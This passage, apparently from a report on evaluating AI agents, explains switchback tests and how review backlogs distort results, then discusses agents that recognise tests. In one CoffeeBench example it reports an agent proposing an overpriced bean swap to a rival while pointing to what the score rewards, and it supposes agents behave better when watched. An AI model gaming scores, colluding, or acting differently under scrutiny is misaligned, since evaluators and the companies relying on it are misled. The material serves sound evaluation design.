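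#### Switching the agent on and off

A single team can instead run a switchback test, using the agent in some periods and not in others, in random order. The self-slowing test is a small version of this, with two speeds instead of on and off.

The main problem is that one period can affect the next. As in the self-slowing test, a backlog can keep output up after the agent slows or stops. If the agent writes 24 drafts a day for five days and the reviewers finish 10 a day, 70 drafts are left waiting. When the original writers return and produce 8 a day, that backlog keeps the reviewers at 10 a day for another 35 working days. A team that switches weekly between the agent and the original writers therefore finishes 10 documents a day in every week, and the test shows no effect even though the true gain is 2 documents a day.

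Carry-over can hide harm in the same way. If a large backlog has slowed the reviewers to 7 reviews a day, they stay slow after the agent stops. The weeks without the agent then look as bad as the weeks with it, so the agent looks harmless.

The team can wait for the backlog to clear before it starts counting again, but waiting 35 days for every five days of testing is rarely practical. Running the agent at 12 drafts a day is easier, since five days then leave only 10 extra drafts, which the reviewers clear in another five days. The team could also set leftover drafts aside at each switch and return to them after the experiment. This measures output correctly in the example, but every period with the agent then starts with an empty queue, so the test would miss any harm that only a long queue causes. Setting drafts aside also doesn't reset reviewers' habits. Reviewers who learned to skim during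 a busy week may keep skimming in a quiet one.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it knows it is being tested, and most of these simulations don't try to hide that they are tests. Sugiura and colleagues give their agents the simulation's rules and scoring method. When GPT-6 Astra proposed swapping overpriced beans, it explained to the rival roaster what "the score recognizes". It may have treated the deal as a clever move in a game, and might be more careful with a real company's accounts. Another agent might behave better in a test than at work.

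The effect of the audit warning in *CoffeeBench* suggests that expecting scrutiny changes how agents behave, although the agents may also have learned from the warning that the trades were unacceptable. A tester can add a similar warning to the document simulation. In half the runs where the agent sees the queues and its score counts drafts, the instructions could add that a manager will check the review queue at the end of the month. If the agent slows down only in those runs, it can evidently connect its speed to the queue, so a lack of information or understanding is unlikely to explain its full speed in the other runs.

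The agent's written reasoning is also worth searching for remarks about being tested, but finding none doesn't prove that the agent was unaware. A comparison with real work is more informative. The team can check whether the agent writes as fast in the live pipeline as it did in the simulation when the queues were equally long. The team can also show the agent the live queue only in randomly chosen periods, leaving time between them for the backlog to clear. The reviewers should know about the experiment because they will have to deal with the drafts.
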